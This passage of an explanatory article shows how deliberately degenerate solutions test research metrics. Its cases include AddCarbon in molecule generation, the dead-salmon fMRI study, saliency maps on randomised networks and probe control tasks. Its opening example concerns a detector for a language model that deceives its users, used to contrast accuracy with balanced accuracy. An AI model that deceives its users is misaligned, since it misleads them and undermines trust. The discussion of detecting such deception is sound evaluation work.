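# Testing a research metric with trivial and deliberately wrong solutions

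## What is a degenerate solution, and what can it prove about a metric?

A metric is a number researchers use to judge how well a method or system performs. Sometimes it directly measures what they care about, such as a program's running time. More often it is a proxy. Researchers can't directly measure whether an explanation of a neural network is true or whether a language model is honest, so they count something else and treat the count as evidence. The property a metric is supposed to track is its target property.

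A degenerate solution is a method or system built so that it certainly lacks the property a metric is meant to measure. Computing its score is one way to check the metric, much as laboratory scientists run an assay on plain water as a negative control. If the degenerate solution scores well, a good score alone cannot show that another method has the property.

Most of the examples in AI research concern neural networks, which are programs that turn an input into an output through many layers of arithmetic. A network's weights are the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic. Training changes the weights little by little until the outputs on a large set of examples are close to the right ones. Random initialisation sets the weights to random numbers before any training. Activations are the numbers the network computes internally while processing an input.

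### From an aim to a number

Suppose a researcher wants to catch a language model when it deceives its users. Nobody can compute that directly, so the researcher might narrow the aim to written transcripts, ask people to label each transcript honest or deceptive, and count how often an automatic detector agrees with the labels. Each step is reasonable but leaves something out. The transcripts don't contain every kind of deception, the labellers miss some lies, and the percentage of agreement counts a missed lie the same as a false alarm. Anything that produces agreement with the labels will raise that percentage, whether or not it has to do with deception.

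Suppose the researcher has 1,000 transcripts, of which 20 are deceptive. A detector that always answers "honest" is right about the other 980, so its accuracy is 98% even though it detects no deception. Its accuracy is high because most of the transcripts are honest. Balanced accuracy corrects for this imbalance by averaging the share of correct answers among the deceptive transcripts with the share among the honest ones. The constant detector gets 0 of 20 and 980 of 980, so its balanced accuracy is (0% + 100%) / 2 = 50%. Random guessing also scores 50% on average. A detector that ignores the transcript and answers "deceptive" with probability *q* will on average be right about a share *q* of the deceptive transcripts and 1 − *q* of the honest ones, and these average to one half whatever *q* is.

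A detector that does read the transcripts might catch 15 of the 20 deceptive ones and raise a false alarm on 49 of the 980 honest ones. Its accuracy would be 94.6%, lower than that of the detector that doesn't read them, but its balanced accuracy would be 85%. This detector is a positive control, a case that has the target property and that a sound metric must therefore score highly. Testers need one because a metric that gave everything a low score would pass every test with a degenerate solution and still be useless.

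A null model is a system that lacks what a method is meant to find because someone has removed it. The usual choice is a network with random weights. A simple baseline, by contrast, is an ordinary method that takes little compute and may have the target property. For example, a detector that searches for phrases such as "don't tell the user" could well catch some real deception, so a good score for it would not by itself count against the metric.

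### What one counterexample proves

Anyone who treats a score as sufficient evidence of the target property assumes that every system scoring above some threshold has that property. A single system that scores above the threshold but lacks the property refutes this assumption, so the test takes little work. But the tester has to know that the system lacks the property, and if people can reasonably dispute that, they can also dispute the result.

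The refutation is narrower than it may look, because it leaves open whether the other high scorers have the property. Probability theory makes the gap plain. Once a system has scored highly, the odds that it has the property are

odds after = odds before × Pr(high score | property) / Pr(high score | no property).

A degenerate solution proves that the denominator of the fraction is not zero. It does not establish how large the denominator is, which depends on what kinds of failed solutions researchers actually submit and how often those score well. If nobody submitted a detector that always gives the same answer, or anything like one, 98% accuracy might still be somewhat informative. But a researcher who reports only the 98% gives readers no reason to think the detector is better than one that always gives the same answer.

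Failing to find a degenerate solution also doesn't prove that a metric is sound. Constant answers get 50% balanced accuracy, as they should. But suppose all 20 deceptive transcripts came from one role-play about a fictional bank, and no honest transcript mentions the bank. A detector that looks for the bank's name would then get 100% on both metrics, and a researcher who had tried only constant answers would miss this problem.

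An interpretability study, which tries to explain how a network works, has an object (the network), a method that produces an explanation, and a metric that scores the explanation. The tester can break either the method or the object. To break the method, the tester gives the metric an explanation that someone made up without looking at the network. If it scores well, the fault lies with the metric or the data behind it. To break the object, the tester runs the ordinary method and metric on a null model, such as a random network. A good score is then harder to interpret. The method may produce spurious findings, the metric may be too lenient, or the null model may have some of the property being studied, since a random network's activations still depend on the words in the sentence it processes.

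### A broken method: AddCarbon

Drug chemistry supplies an unusually clean example of the broken method. Chemists would like computers to propose new molecules worth making, and Brown, Fiscato and colleagues (2018), in *GuacaMol*, turned part of that aim into a set of benchmarks. A generator gets a training set from ChEMBL, a database of molecules that chemists have synthesised and tested, and must produce new molecules of the same general kind. It receives five scores between 0 and 1:

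- Validity is the share of 10,000 generated molecules that standard chemistry software can parse.
- Uniqueness is the share of distinct molecules among 10,000 valid ones.
- Novelty is the share of 10,000 distinct molecules that do not appear in the dataset.
- The KL score compares the generated molecules with the training set on descriptors such as molecular weight. For each descriptor the software computes a Kullback–Leibler divergence *D*, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another, and the score is the average of exp(−*D*).
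- The FCD score rests on the Fréchet ChemNet Distance. Software feeds both sets of molecules to ChemNet, a network trained to predict biological activity, and measures how far apart the means and covariances of the activations lie. The score is exp(−0.2 × distance).

In *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization*, Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019) tested AddCarbon, a generator that has learned no chemistry. It works on SMILES, a notation that writes molecules as text, with the letter C for a carbon atom. AddCarbon picks a random molecule from the training set, inserts one C at a random position, and returns the result if it is a valid molecule not in the training set. The table gives its scores as they appear in *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, a summary of the paper, beside three of GuacaMol's baselines. The SMILES LSTM is a neural network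 that writes molecules character by character. The VAE (variational autoencoder) is a neural network that compresses molecules into short lists of numbers and decodes such lists into new molecules. The random sampler returns training molecules unchanged.

| Score | AddCarbon | SMILES LSTM | VAE | Random sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | 1.000 | 0.959 | 0.870 | 1.000 |
| Uniqueness | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
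| Novelty | 1.000 | 0.912 | 0.974 | 0.000 |
| KL | 0.982 | 0.991 | 0.982 | 0.998 |
| FCD | 0.871 | 0.913 | 0.863 | 0.929 |

AddCarbon equals or beats the VAE on every line. Its validity and novelty are perfect because it discards any molecule that would fail either check. The novelty score only checks for exact matches, so a molecule one atom away from a known drug counts as new. One extra carbon barely changes a molecule's weight or its other descriptors, which keeps the two distribution scores high. Undoing the exponential in the FCD score gives distances of about 0.69 for AddCarbon and 0.74 for the VAE, against 0.37 for real training molecules.

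The random sampler shows that the same system can be a positive control for one property and a degenerate solution for another. Brown and colleagues use it as a positive control for resemblance to known molecules, to show what KL and FCD scores a good model could achieve. For invention it is a degenerate solution, and it correctly gets a novelty score of zero. GuacaMol therefore guards against copying, but not against copying with one change.

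So the five scores together are not enough to show that a generator can do more than lightly edit the molecules it was given, though this doesn't mean that the LSTM only edits. Brown and colleagues cite laboratory work in which chemists made compounds proposed by a SMILES LSTM and found them active against their biological targets, which is far better evidence than any of the five scores. It is still fair to be suspicious of the rest of the field. Tripp and Hernández-Lobato (2023), in *Genetic algorithms are strong baselines for molecule generation*, compared AddCarbon with ten published neural models on another dataset, ZINC 250k. AddCarbon's output was 100% valid, 99.94% novel and 99.86% unique, and nearly all the neural models also scored close to 100%. They suggest that newer generators may also be producing variants of known molecules, only less directly, but they leave that question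 for future work, and the benchmark scores cannot settle it.

A weak degenerate solution can make a metric look more reliable than it is. *Molecular generation by Fast Assembly of (Deep)SMILES fragments* lists GuacaMol results for a "Negative control" that scores 1.000 for validity, 0.947 for novelty and 0.397 for FCD. The low FCD score makes FCD look like a good safeguard against failures that validity and novelty miss, but AddCarbon, another degenerate solution, scores 0.871 on FCD.

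Other measurements do expose AddCarbon, but they can also fail to distinguish it from neural models. In *Sc2Mol*, Liao, Xie and colleagues (2022) gave generators the bare carbon skeleton of a molecule and counted how often they recovered the original. AddCarbon scored above 70% on validity, uniqueness and novelty but recovered no originals. The four neural models used for comparison also recovered none, while Liao and colleagues' own model recovered 4.93%. On this task, the recovery rate therefore separates their model from the others but cannot rank the others.

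Researchers still use the old scores. In *Beyond Flat Walks* (2026), all five generators compared have a uniqueness of 1.000, so that score can't distinguish them. The best generator in *Higher-Order Molecular Grammars for Generative and Foundation Models in Chemistry* (2026) has an FCD score of 84.4%, slightly below AddCarbon's 87.1%. The comparison is rough because real training molecules score 96.1% in that paper and 92.9% in GuacaMol.

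A program that searches for high scores can also find degenerate solutions that nobody intended, unlike AddCarbon, which was built deliberately. Renz and colleagues showed this in a second experiment. For each of three proteins, they split data on which molecules act on it into two halves and trained a classifier on each half to predict activity. Three generators then searched for molecules that the first classifier would score highly, and the second classifier scored the same molecules as a check. If the molecules had been active, both scores should have risen together. Instead, the first score rose above the second for every protein and every generator, and at times the second stalled or fell while the first kept rising. Many of the top-scoring molecules contained structures that a medicinal chemist would immediately reject, including long chains of atoms that nobody could synthesise.

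### A broken object: the dead salmon

The best-known broken object is a dead salmon. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) divides a brain into thousands of small cubes, called voxels, and researchers test each one for a change in signal while the subject performs a task. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put the salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what the people were feeling. A standard analysis found a significant response to the photographs in 16 of 8,064 voxels at a threshold of p < 0.001, including several in a cluster inside the brain cavity.

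The fault was that the analysis did not correct for multiple comparisons. At a threshold of p < 0.001, about one test in a thousand gives a false alarm when there is no real effect, so 8,064 tests should yield about eight. The analysis also smooths the signal across neighbouring voxels, so false alarms tend to cluster and look like active regions. When Bennett and colleagues applied either of two standard corrections for the number of tests, no voxel remained significant, even at much looser thresholds.

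Published studies also used uncorrected analyses like this one. In the full paper a year later, Bennett and colleagues counted 260 fMRI studies of the relevant type in the 2008 volume of the journal *NeuroImage*, of which 193 (74%) had corrected for multiple comparisons and 67 had not. The salmon result could not show that any particular finding in those 67 studies was false, only that an uncorrected cluster of voxels was poor evidence for it.

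The salmon and AddCarbon expose different kinds of fault. The fMRI researchers were measuring a relevant quantity, but their threshold for ruling out chance was too low, so a known correction was enough. No such correction would help with AddCarbon, and ten times as many molecules would not change its novelty score, because a molecule can be absent from a list without being a new idea in chemistry. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes a similar distinction between errors of estimation, which include missing corrections, and cases where "the quantity measured is not the one the claim is about".

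The same paper applies the salmon example to neural networks. It uses "dead salmon" for any case in which a full analysis of a system with no relevant mechanism still returns an explanation. In a minimal example, the researchers gave 300 sentences from film reviews to BERT, a language network, with random weights, and looked for directions in its activations that correlated with whether a review was favourable. They found some at p < 0.05 without correcting for multiple comparisons. They omitted the correction on purpose, and they do not expect these weak correlations to survive one. They consider the harder cases to be findings that are well above chance but no stronger in a trained network than in a randomised one. Correcting for multiple comparisons does not rule these out. Researchers can detect them only by running the same analysis on a random network and comparing the results, which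 the paper calls "a low bar".

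## What happened when saliency maps were computed on randomised networks?

Work on saliency maps made comparison with a random network a standard test. A saliency map marks the parts of an input that supposedly mattered to a network's output. The map is faithful if the pixels it marks are the ones the network relied on. Nobody knows in advance which pixels those are, so researchers often judged the maps by eye, and a map of a bird photograph looked right if it highlighted the bird. In 2018 a group at Google Brain found that some methods produced almost the same convincing map when the network's weights were random.

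### How the methods work

Let x be an image, written as a list of pixel values, and let S(x) be the network's score for one class, such as "bird". The simplest map is the gradient,

E(x) = ∂S/∂x,

which gives each pixel a number for how fast the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. Gradient times input multiplies this number by the pixel's own value:

E(x) = x ⊙ ∂S/∂x,

where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel.

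The gradient misses an input whose effect has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives the example of a network with one input, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). ReLU is a common step in neural networks that replaces negative numbers with zero. As x rises from 0 to 1 the output rises from 0 to 1, and after that it stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is therefore zero, although x is the only thing that could have produced the output. Integrated Gradients solves this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline x̄, usually a black image, to the real image:

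E(x) = (x − x̄) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα.

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average is one half, and multiplying it by x − x̄ = 2 gives 1, which equals the change in the output.

The other three methods depart further from the plain gradient. A gradient is computed by working backwards from the output to the pixels, and Guided Backpropagation sets every negative value to zero at each ReLU along the way. The resulting maps are crisp, but they cannot show which pixels counted against the class, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*. GradCAM uses the network's last convolutional layer, a stack of coarse grids that record where in the image learned patterns occur. It weights each grid by its average gradient, adds them up and keeps the positive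 part. Guided GradCAM multiplies the GradCAM map by the Guided Backpropagation map to get finer detail.

### The 2018 experiments

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) began with a degenerate solution, an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in a picture. An edge detector uses no network or training data, so its output cannot explain a network's decision. Yet its output looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps and often highlighted the object the network had identified. Accepting a map because it looked right would therefore have meant accepting the edge detector's output too.

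The resemblance alone did not prove that the saliency methods ignored the network, because a faithful map would also show edges if the network relied on edges. Adebayo and colleagues therefore kept the image fixed and changed the network in two ways.

The parameter randomisation test replaced learned weights with random ones. The cascading version started at the top layer, nearest the output, and worked down until the whole network was random, with a new map computed at every step. The independent version randomised one layer at a time and left the others with their trained weights. The tests on photographs used Inception v3, a network trained to classify ImageNet pictures, and randomised it in 17 steps. Other tests used smaller networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes.

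In the data randomisation test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels of the two smaller datasets and trained networks to predict the shuffled labels with more than 95% accuracy. Because the labels were now unrelated to the images, a network could only memorise them, and it did no better than chance on new images. The researchers then compared its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the true labels, using the same test images.

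The similarity of two maps was measured in four ways. Two were Spearman rank correlations, which compare the order in which the maps rank the pixels, one using signed values and the other absolute values. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches of the two maps. The fourth measure correlates histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which summarise the directions of the edges in each map. Identical maps score 1 on all four. To find out what unrelated maps score, gradient maps were compared with random noise, and the average was within 0.002 of zero on every measure.

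The table summarises what they found in the parameter test.

| Method | Map after randomising the weights | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes | Passes |
| GradCAM | Changes | Passes |
| Gradient times input | Still shows the object, but signed rank correlation falls to about zero | Mixed |
| Integrated Gradients | Still shows the object, but signed rank correlation falls to about zero | Mixed |
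| Guided Backpropagation | Almost no change | Fails |
| Guided GradCAM | Almost no change | Fails |

Adebayo and colleagues took a network trained to estimate a child's age from a bone X-ray and computed the Guided Backpropagation map for one image. They then replaced all the network's weights with random ones and computed the map again. The two maps were virtually indistinguishable, so a doctor could not have learned from either one how the trained network estimated the age.

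Two details complicate the division into passes and failures. Adebayo and colleagues count GradCAM as a pass, but its SSIM similarity scores for Inception v3 stayed as high as those of the two methods that failed. The evidence from shuffled labels is also weaker than the evidence from random weights. Guided Backpropagation maps changed visibly when the labels were shuffled, but they still marked most of the digit as important, so someone who saw only the map from the network trained on shuffled labels could easily have taken it for a sensible explanation.

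Every explanation method has invariances, meaning changes to the network or the data that don't affect the method's output. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that a method is unsuitable for any task that requires the explanation to respond to such a change. For example, someone who wants to find a fault in a network's weights can't use a map that stays the same whatever the weights are. The map may still contain some information about the network's architecture, which is how its layers are arranged before any training, and they allow that it could serve a task for which the architecture is enough.

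"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also showed how an architecture alone can produce edges. Its example is a network that slides a single filter, a 3×3 grid of weights, over a grey image, applies ReLU at every position and adds up the results. Away from the border, the gradient at a pixel depends only on the filter and on which of the nine positions around that pixel have a positive value before the ReLU. In a uniform region all nine are in the same state, so the gradient is the same everywhere. At an edge some are positive and others negative, so the gradient differs from its surroundings and the edge shows up in the map, even when the weights are random.

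### Why Integrated Gradients seemed not to change

The mixed result for Integrated Gradients had already caused a dispute. Adebayo and colleagues first reported their findings in a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), where the rank correlation between the Integrated Gradients maps of trained and randomised networks stayed close to 1 on MNIST. Two of the method's inventors, Sundararajan and Taly, replied in *A Note about* (2018) that the correlation was high because of the way it had been computed.

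Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. With a black baseline, x − x̄ is zero at these pixels, so every Integrated Gradients map is also zero there, whatever the network's weights. Taking absolute values makes nearly all the remaining pixels positive. The black pixels therefore rank lowest in the maps from both the trained and the randomised network, which by itself pushes the rank correlation between the maps close to 1.

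When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels but still took absolute values, the correlation dropped to about 0.4 as soon as the top layer was random. They explained the remaining correlation by noting that a map from a random network amounts to the image multiplied by random numbers. Two such maps of the same image had an average correlation of 0.424 because they share the image as a factor. When they kept the signs and used all the pixels, the correlation fell to zero. The full paper by Adebayo and colleagues, written after this reply, reports both versions of the rank correlation and gives the same explanation, that the input dominates the product of input and gradient.

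Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) tested this explanation in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* by removing the factor x − x̄. Without it, the Integrated Gradients maps of an Inception network looked random from the third step of the cascade on, and their SSIM with the original maps was about half what it was with the factor. For the language network BERT, trained to tell favourable sentences from unfavourable ones, the maps changed with or without the factor. A language network represents each word by a long list of numbers, and a word's importance is the sum over that list, in which positive and negative values tend to cancel. The same method can therefore look insensitive to randomisation on images and sensitive to it on text.

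Integrated Gradients does depend on the weights, but readers can't tell this from absolute values alone. The mistake comes mainly from judging the picture by eye. Sundararajan and Taly add that they have not shown such explanations to be trustworthy, only that the workshop paper did not show them to be untrustworthy.

Guided Backpropagation has no input factor, so its failure needs another explanation. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) attributes it to the altered backward pass. In many methods that change the rules of backpropagation, the signal converges on much the same pattern whichever class it started from. Methods that use the true gradient do not have this problem. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes that such maps show the input information the network used. On that account, researchers were wrong to read them as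 scores of how much each pixel mattered, which is what people usually want to know.

### Does the verdict depend on the images?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the original test used images on which a good method could also fail. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so a map that highlights the digit is probably right for the trained network and may also be reasonable for a random network, which has nothing else to respond to. The two maps would then agree even if the method were perfectly faithful to both networks. ImageNet photographs, which tend to show one centred object, could have the same effect.

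They put the objection in causal terms. The task determines what the trained network learns and also which images the tester uses, so a comparison on one task mixes up the effect of the network with the effect of the task. They propose to combine the results from several tasks *t*:

effect(x) = Σₜ [map(x, Mₜ) − map(x, M′)] × Pr(t | x),

where Mₜ is a network trained on task *t* and M′ is a random one. The original test is the special case in which every task is an ordinary one.

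Yona and Greenfeld then built tasks in which the right map had to differ from the map of a random network:

- They deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to tell the halved digits from the whole ones. On an ordinary, whole digit, the Guided Backpropagation map of this network looked clearly different from that of a random network.
- They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the addition. Both reached 99% accuracy. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the digit for one network and the added shape for the other.
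- They placed two small ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one that belonged to a chosen group of five classes. It reached an accuracy of about 77%. In the examples shown, the map for this network covered only the espresso, whereas the map for a random network covered both pictures.

The plain gradient gave similar results, so both methods pass on these tasks. This refutes the general claim that Guided Backpropagation maps do not depend on the model. The evidence is example pictures without similarity scores, but a few clear examples are enough to refute such a general claim. Yona and Greenfeld did not repeat the test with shuffled labels.

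Their result does not overturn the narrower conclusion from 2018. The person looking at the bone X-ray still gets the same map from a trained network and a random one, and knowing that the method responds to the network on another task does not help with that image. Yona and Greenfeld also acknowledge that their redesigned test may be too easy to separate good methods from bad ones, because a method passes if its maps change on at least one task.

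The test's result can also depend on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) applied the test to three networks that find and label objects in photographs. They scored by eye how much the maps changed on 15 detections. Guided Backpropagation scored 7 on a detector called EfficientDet-D0, 5 on SSD and 1 on Faster R-CNN. They conclude that the choice of network matters more than the choice of saliency method. Part of the reason is that EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so Guided Backpropagation has nothing to modify and behaves like the plain gradient. With Faster R-CNN, randomising the weights produced a checkerboard pattern in the maps, which raised their SSIM with the originals.

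### Noise passes the test

The original test was meant to check whether a method depends on the network at all. Researchers soon also began to use it as a metric, ranking methods by how much their maps changed. A degenerate method that outputs fresh random noise each time passes with a nearly perfect score, even though its maps contain no information about the network.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved this for the similarity measures in use. For two patches A and B with means μ, variances σ² and covariance σ_AB, SSIM is

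(2μ_A μ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂),

where C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If the covariance is not negative, the absolute value of this product is smallest when the covariance is zero, and independent noise has zero covariance. The first fraction is at most 1 in size, so SSIM is then at most C₂/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂). For pixel values between 0 and 1 the usual choice of C₂ is 0.0009. If each patch has a variance of 0.05, the limit is about 0.009. Binder and colleagues prove similar results for rank correlation and for squared error.

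This affects the ranking of real methods, because gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise. When the gradient map changes a lot after randomisation, part of the change may come from noise that was already in the map. The test can't separate that part from sensitivity to the weights, so a low similarity score does not make the gradient a better explanation than a smoother map.

A second argument is that randomising in a cascade from the top leaves the lower layers with their learned weights for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can, and a faithful map must leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues showed this by randomising everything above layer 12 in VGG-16, an image network. They made the maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of methods that pass a share of the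 output score back from layer to layer. After randomisation, the outlines of a fish and the features of a face still stood out, and the lake and the grass were still blank.

Strong activations also tend to keep their influence under random weights. Suppose a neuron receives two groups with the same number of inputs, and every input in the strong group is at least ten times as large as any in the weak group. If the weights come from a normal distribution with mean zero and the strong group's total contribution is positive, Binder and colleagues' theorem implies that the weak group's total has at most about a 3% chance of exceeding it. Many networks, including ResNet-34, also have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of ResNet-34, its scores for the 1,000 classes stayed strongly correlated with the original ones,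 so a faithful map should hardly have changed either.

These points explain why maps stay similar while part of the network is intact. They do not fully explain the 2018 result, because Guided Backpropagation maps stayed almost the same even when every layer was random.

Binder and colleagues also found evidence that the randomisation test ranks methods in the wrong order. In each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they blurred the 30 regions that a map marked as most important and measured how far the network's score for its prediction fell. By this measure, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, whereas the randomisation test ranks Guided Backpropagation below all three.

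The blurring test isn't reliable either. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) compared more than 15 saliency methods on over 2,000 images with a test of the same type, varying what they put in place of the important pixels. The ranking of the methods depended heavily on the replacement. They proved that even for a linear model, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input are among the best methods if the replacement is zero, while the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages maps over noisy copies of the image, are best if the tester adds uniform noise to the pixels. A disagreement between the blurring and randomisation tests therefore doesn't show which test is wrong.

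Binder and colleagues accept the principle behind the 2018 test, that changing the weights should change the explanation. They advise using the test only to find out whether randomisation has an effect, not to rank methods that pass it.

### Repairs and present use

Some researchers responded to the original test by changing the saliency methods. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) altered gradient times input so that the outline of a digit disappeared from the map when the network had learned shuffled labels. This removes one known fault, but because the method was designed to pass the test, passing it is weak evidence of faithfulness.

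*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposed two new versions of the Model Parameter Randomisation Test (MPRT). One of them, Smooth MPRT, reduces the effect of noise by adding small random disturbances to the image, usually 50 times, and averaging the resulting maps before comparing them. It also randomises the network from the bottom up, so that learned features do not survive in the lower layers. The gradient-based methods lost a little of their advantage, as Binder and colleagues' theory predicts, while Guided Backpropagation scored about the same as before. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

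Efficient MPRT does without a similarity measure. It sorts the values in a map into bins, computes the entropy ξ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ from the share pᵢ in each bin, and compares the map *e* of the trained network with the map *ê* of a fully random one:

score = (ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e).

The idea is that a random network has nothing orderly to explain, so a faithful map of it should be more disordered than a map of the trained network. Random noise is about equally disordered for both networks and should score close to zero. Hedström and colleagues included a random map in their comparison as a degenerate solution. It consistently scored lower than under the original test, but in some settings GradCAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP ranked slightly below it. Guided Backpropagation moved above the gradient-based methods, reversing the 2018 ranking.

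They then checked the three versions of the test by measuring whether each gave stable results under small disturbances and different results under large ones. A perfect test would score 1. Across 16 combinations of dataset, network and set of methods, one of the new versions came first every time, but no score was higher than 0.74. All the saliency methods they examined, including Guided Backpropagation, changed to some degree when the network was randomised, so the test no longer excluded any of them when used as a yes-or-no question.

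The test is still widely used. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it among the metrics for fidelity. Some researchers conclude more from a pass than the test can support. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) introduces an image classifier with built-in saliency maps. After randomisation, the maps' correlation with the originals fell below 0.5, which the paper takes as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". Low similarity is evidence that the maps don't depend on the image alone, but noise would have scored even lower. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which includes a checklist for reporting such results, describes the two tests of 2018 as necessary but not sufficient.

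Other recent papers take the objections into account. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports rank correlation and HOG similarity but leaves out SSIM, citing Binder and colleagues, although their proof also covers rank correlation. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten layers chosen at random instead of working from the top down, and adds a separate test that shuffles the image's pixels. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports a clear failure of one of its own methods, SplitLRP, whose maps had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals after randomisation. The researchers had randomised only the last three layers of VGG-16, so some similarity was expected, but the maps from other methods changed much more under the same treatment. They present the test as one diagnostic among several.

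*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) uses the test for its original purpose. The paper's new maps looked like the output of an edge detector, so the researchers randomised the whole network and computed the maps again for 100 ImageNet photographs. The new and original maps had a correlation of 0.278, and their highlighted regions overlapped in 4.2% of their combined area. An edge detector would have returned identical pictures both times, so the resemblance was misleading in this case.

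Whether a map passes the test can still depend on the similarity measure. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of a network for medical images, the network's built-in map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original after full randomisation, which looks like a clear failure. But the highest-scoring tenths of the two maps overlapped by 10.9%, against about 10% for two unrelated maps, and the rank correlation was negative. Cosine similarity is a poor measure for smooth maps without negative values, because two unrelated maps that both vary by about 20% around the same positive average already have a cosine similarity of about 1/(1 + 0.2²), or 0.96.

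*GNN-VIEW* (2026) adds a control that would have helped in the dispute over Integrated Gradients. The paper explains a weather model's predictions, including a case from Hurricane Laura, and compares the trained model's saliency maps with those of five randomised copies. It also compares both kinds of map with the raw input. If a randomised model's map closely resembles its input, the tester can see that the method is copying the input into the map, and can judge the trained model's map accordingly.

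## Can a probe score well when there is nothing to find?

Researchers often use a probe, a small classifier, to find out what a network has computed from its input. They run examples labelled with some property through the network, keeping its weights fixed, and train the probe to predict the labels from the activations at one layer. If the probe is accurate on new examples, they usually conclude that the activations encode the property.

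High accuracy is ambiguous here because the probe itself learns from labelled examples. Suppose it is trained to predict a word's part of speech. Most English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that can identify each word could memorize that "table" is a noun and "of" is a preposition. It would be accurate even if the network had computed nothing about grammar.

### Random labels as a control

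Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They used the Penn Treebank, a collection of sentences in which people have marked every word with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary, with about the same frequencies as the real tags, and gave every occurrence of the word that tag. The word "love" might become a number wherever it appears. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The selectivity of a probe is

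selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

The table shows Hewitt and Liang's results for the first layer of ELMo, a language network that represents each word in the context of its sentence. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each tag, while the other probes are small neural networks with one hidden layer. All numbers are percentages or differences between percentages.

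| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Replacing the linear probe with the large neural one raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones. Dropout, which switches off parts of a probe at random during training, was the most popular way to keep probes from learning too much, but here it slightly reduced selectivity. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units worked much better and barely reduced accuracy.

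On a harder task, finding the word on which each word depends grammatically, the large probe did better with random labels than with real ones. The control attached each vocabulary word, at random, to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The probe scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control. The control score shows that the probe could memorise on a large scale, so its score on the real task could reflect either memorisation or grammar.

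Hewitt and Liang also tried a null model, which passes ELMo's context-free word vectors through a network with random weights. The large probe tagged 97.1% of words correctly from the null model's activations and 97.0% from ELMo's second layer, so on accuracy alone, training seems to have added nothing to that layer. The linear probe's scores were also close, at 96.3% for the null model and 96.6% for ELMo, but its accuracy on random tags was about 76% for the null model and 65% for ELMo. Words are therefore harder to identify from ELMo's second layer, yet the probe tags them just as well. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe relies less on word identity there and more on something ELMo has learned from context.

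### Is memorising a fault?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agreed that probing needs controls but objected to using a task that gives each word a fixed random tag. Such a task removes ambiguity as well as grammar, since in the real task a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. A rule with no learned parameters can also solve the control task almost perfectly by looking up each word's tag in the training data and guessing the most common tag for words that do not appear there. If 3% of the words in a test are new and the most common tag is right for 13% of those, the rule scores 1 − 0.03 × 0.87, or about 97.4%. Choosing probes for high selectivity means choosing probes that memorise badly, and Pimentel and colleagues see no reason to penalise memorisation when learning words is a large part of knowing a language.

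Their deeper objection concerns the target property. If the question is how much information the activations R contain about a tag T, the natural measure is the mutual information

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R),

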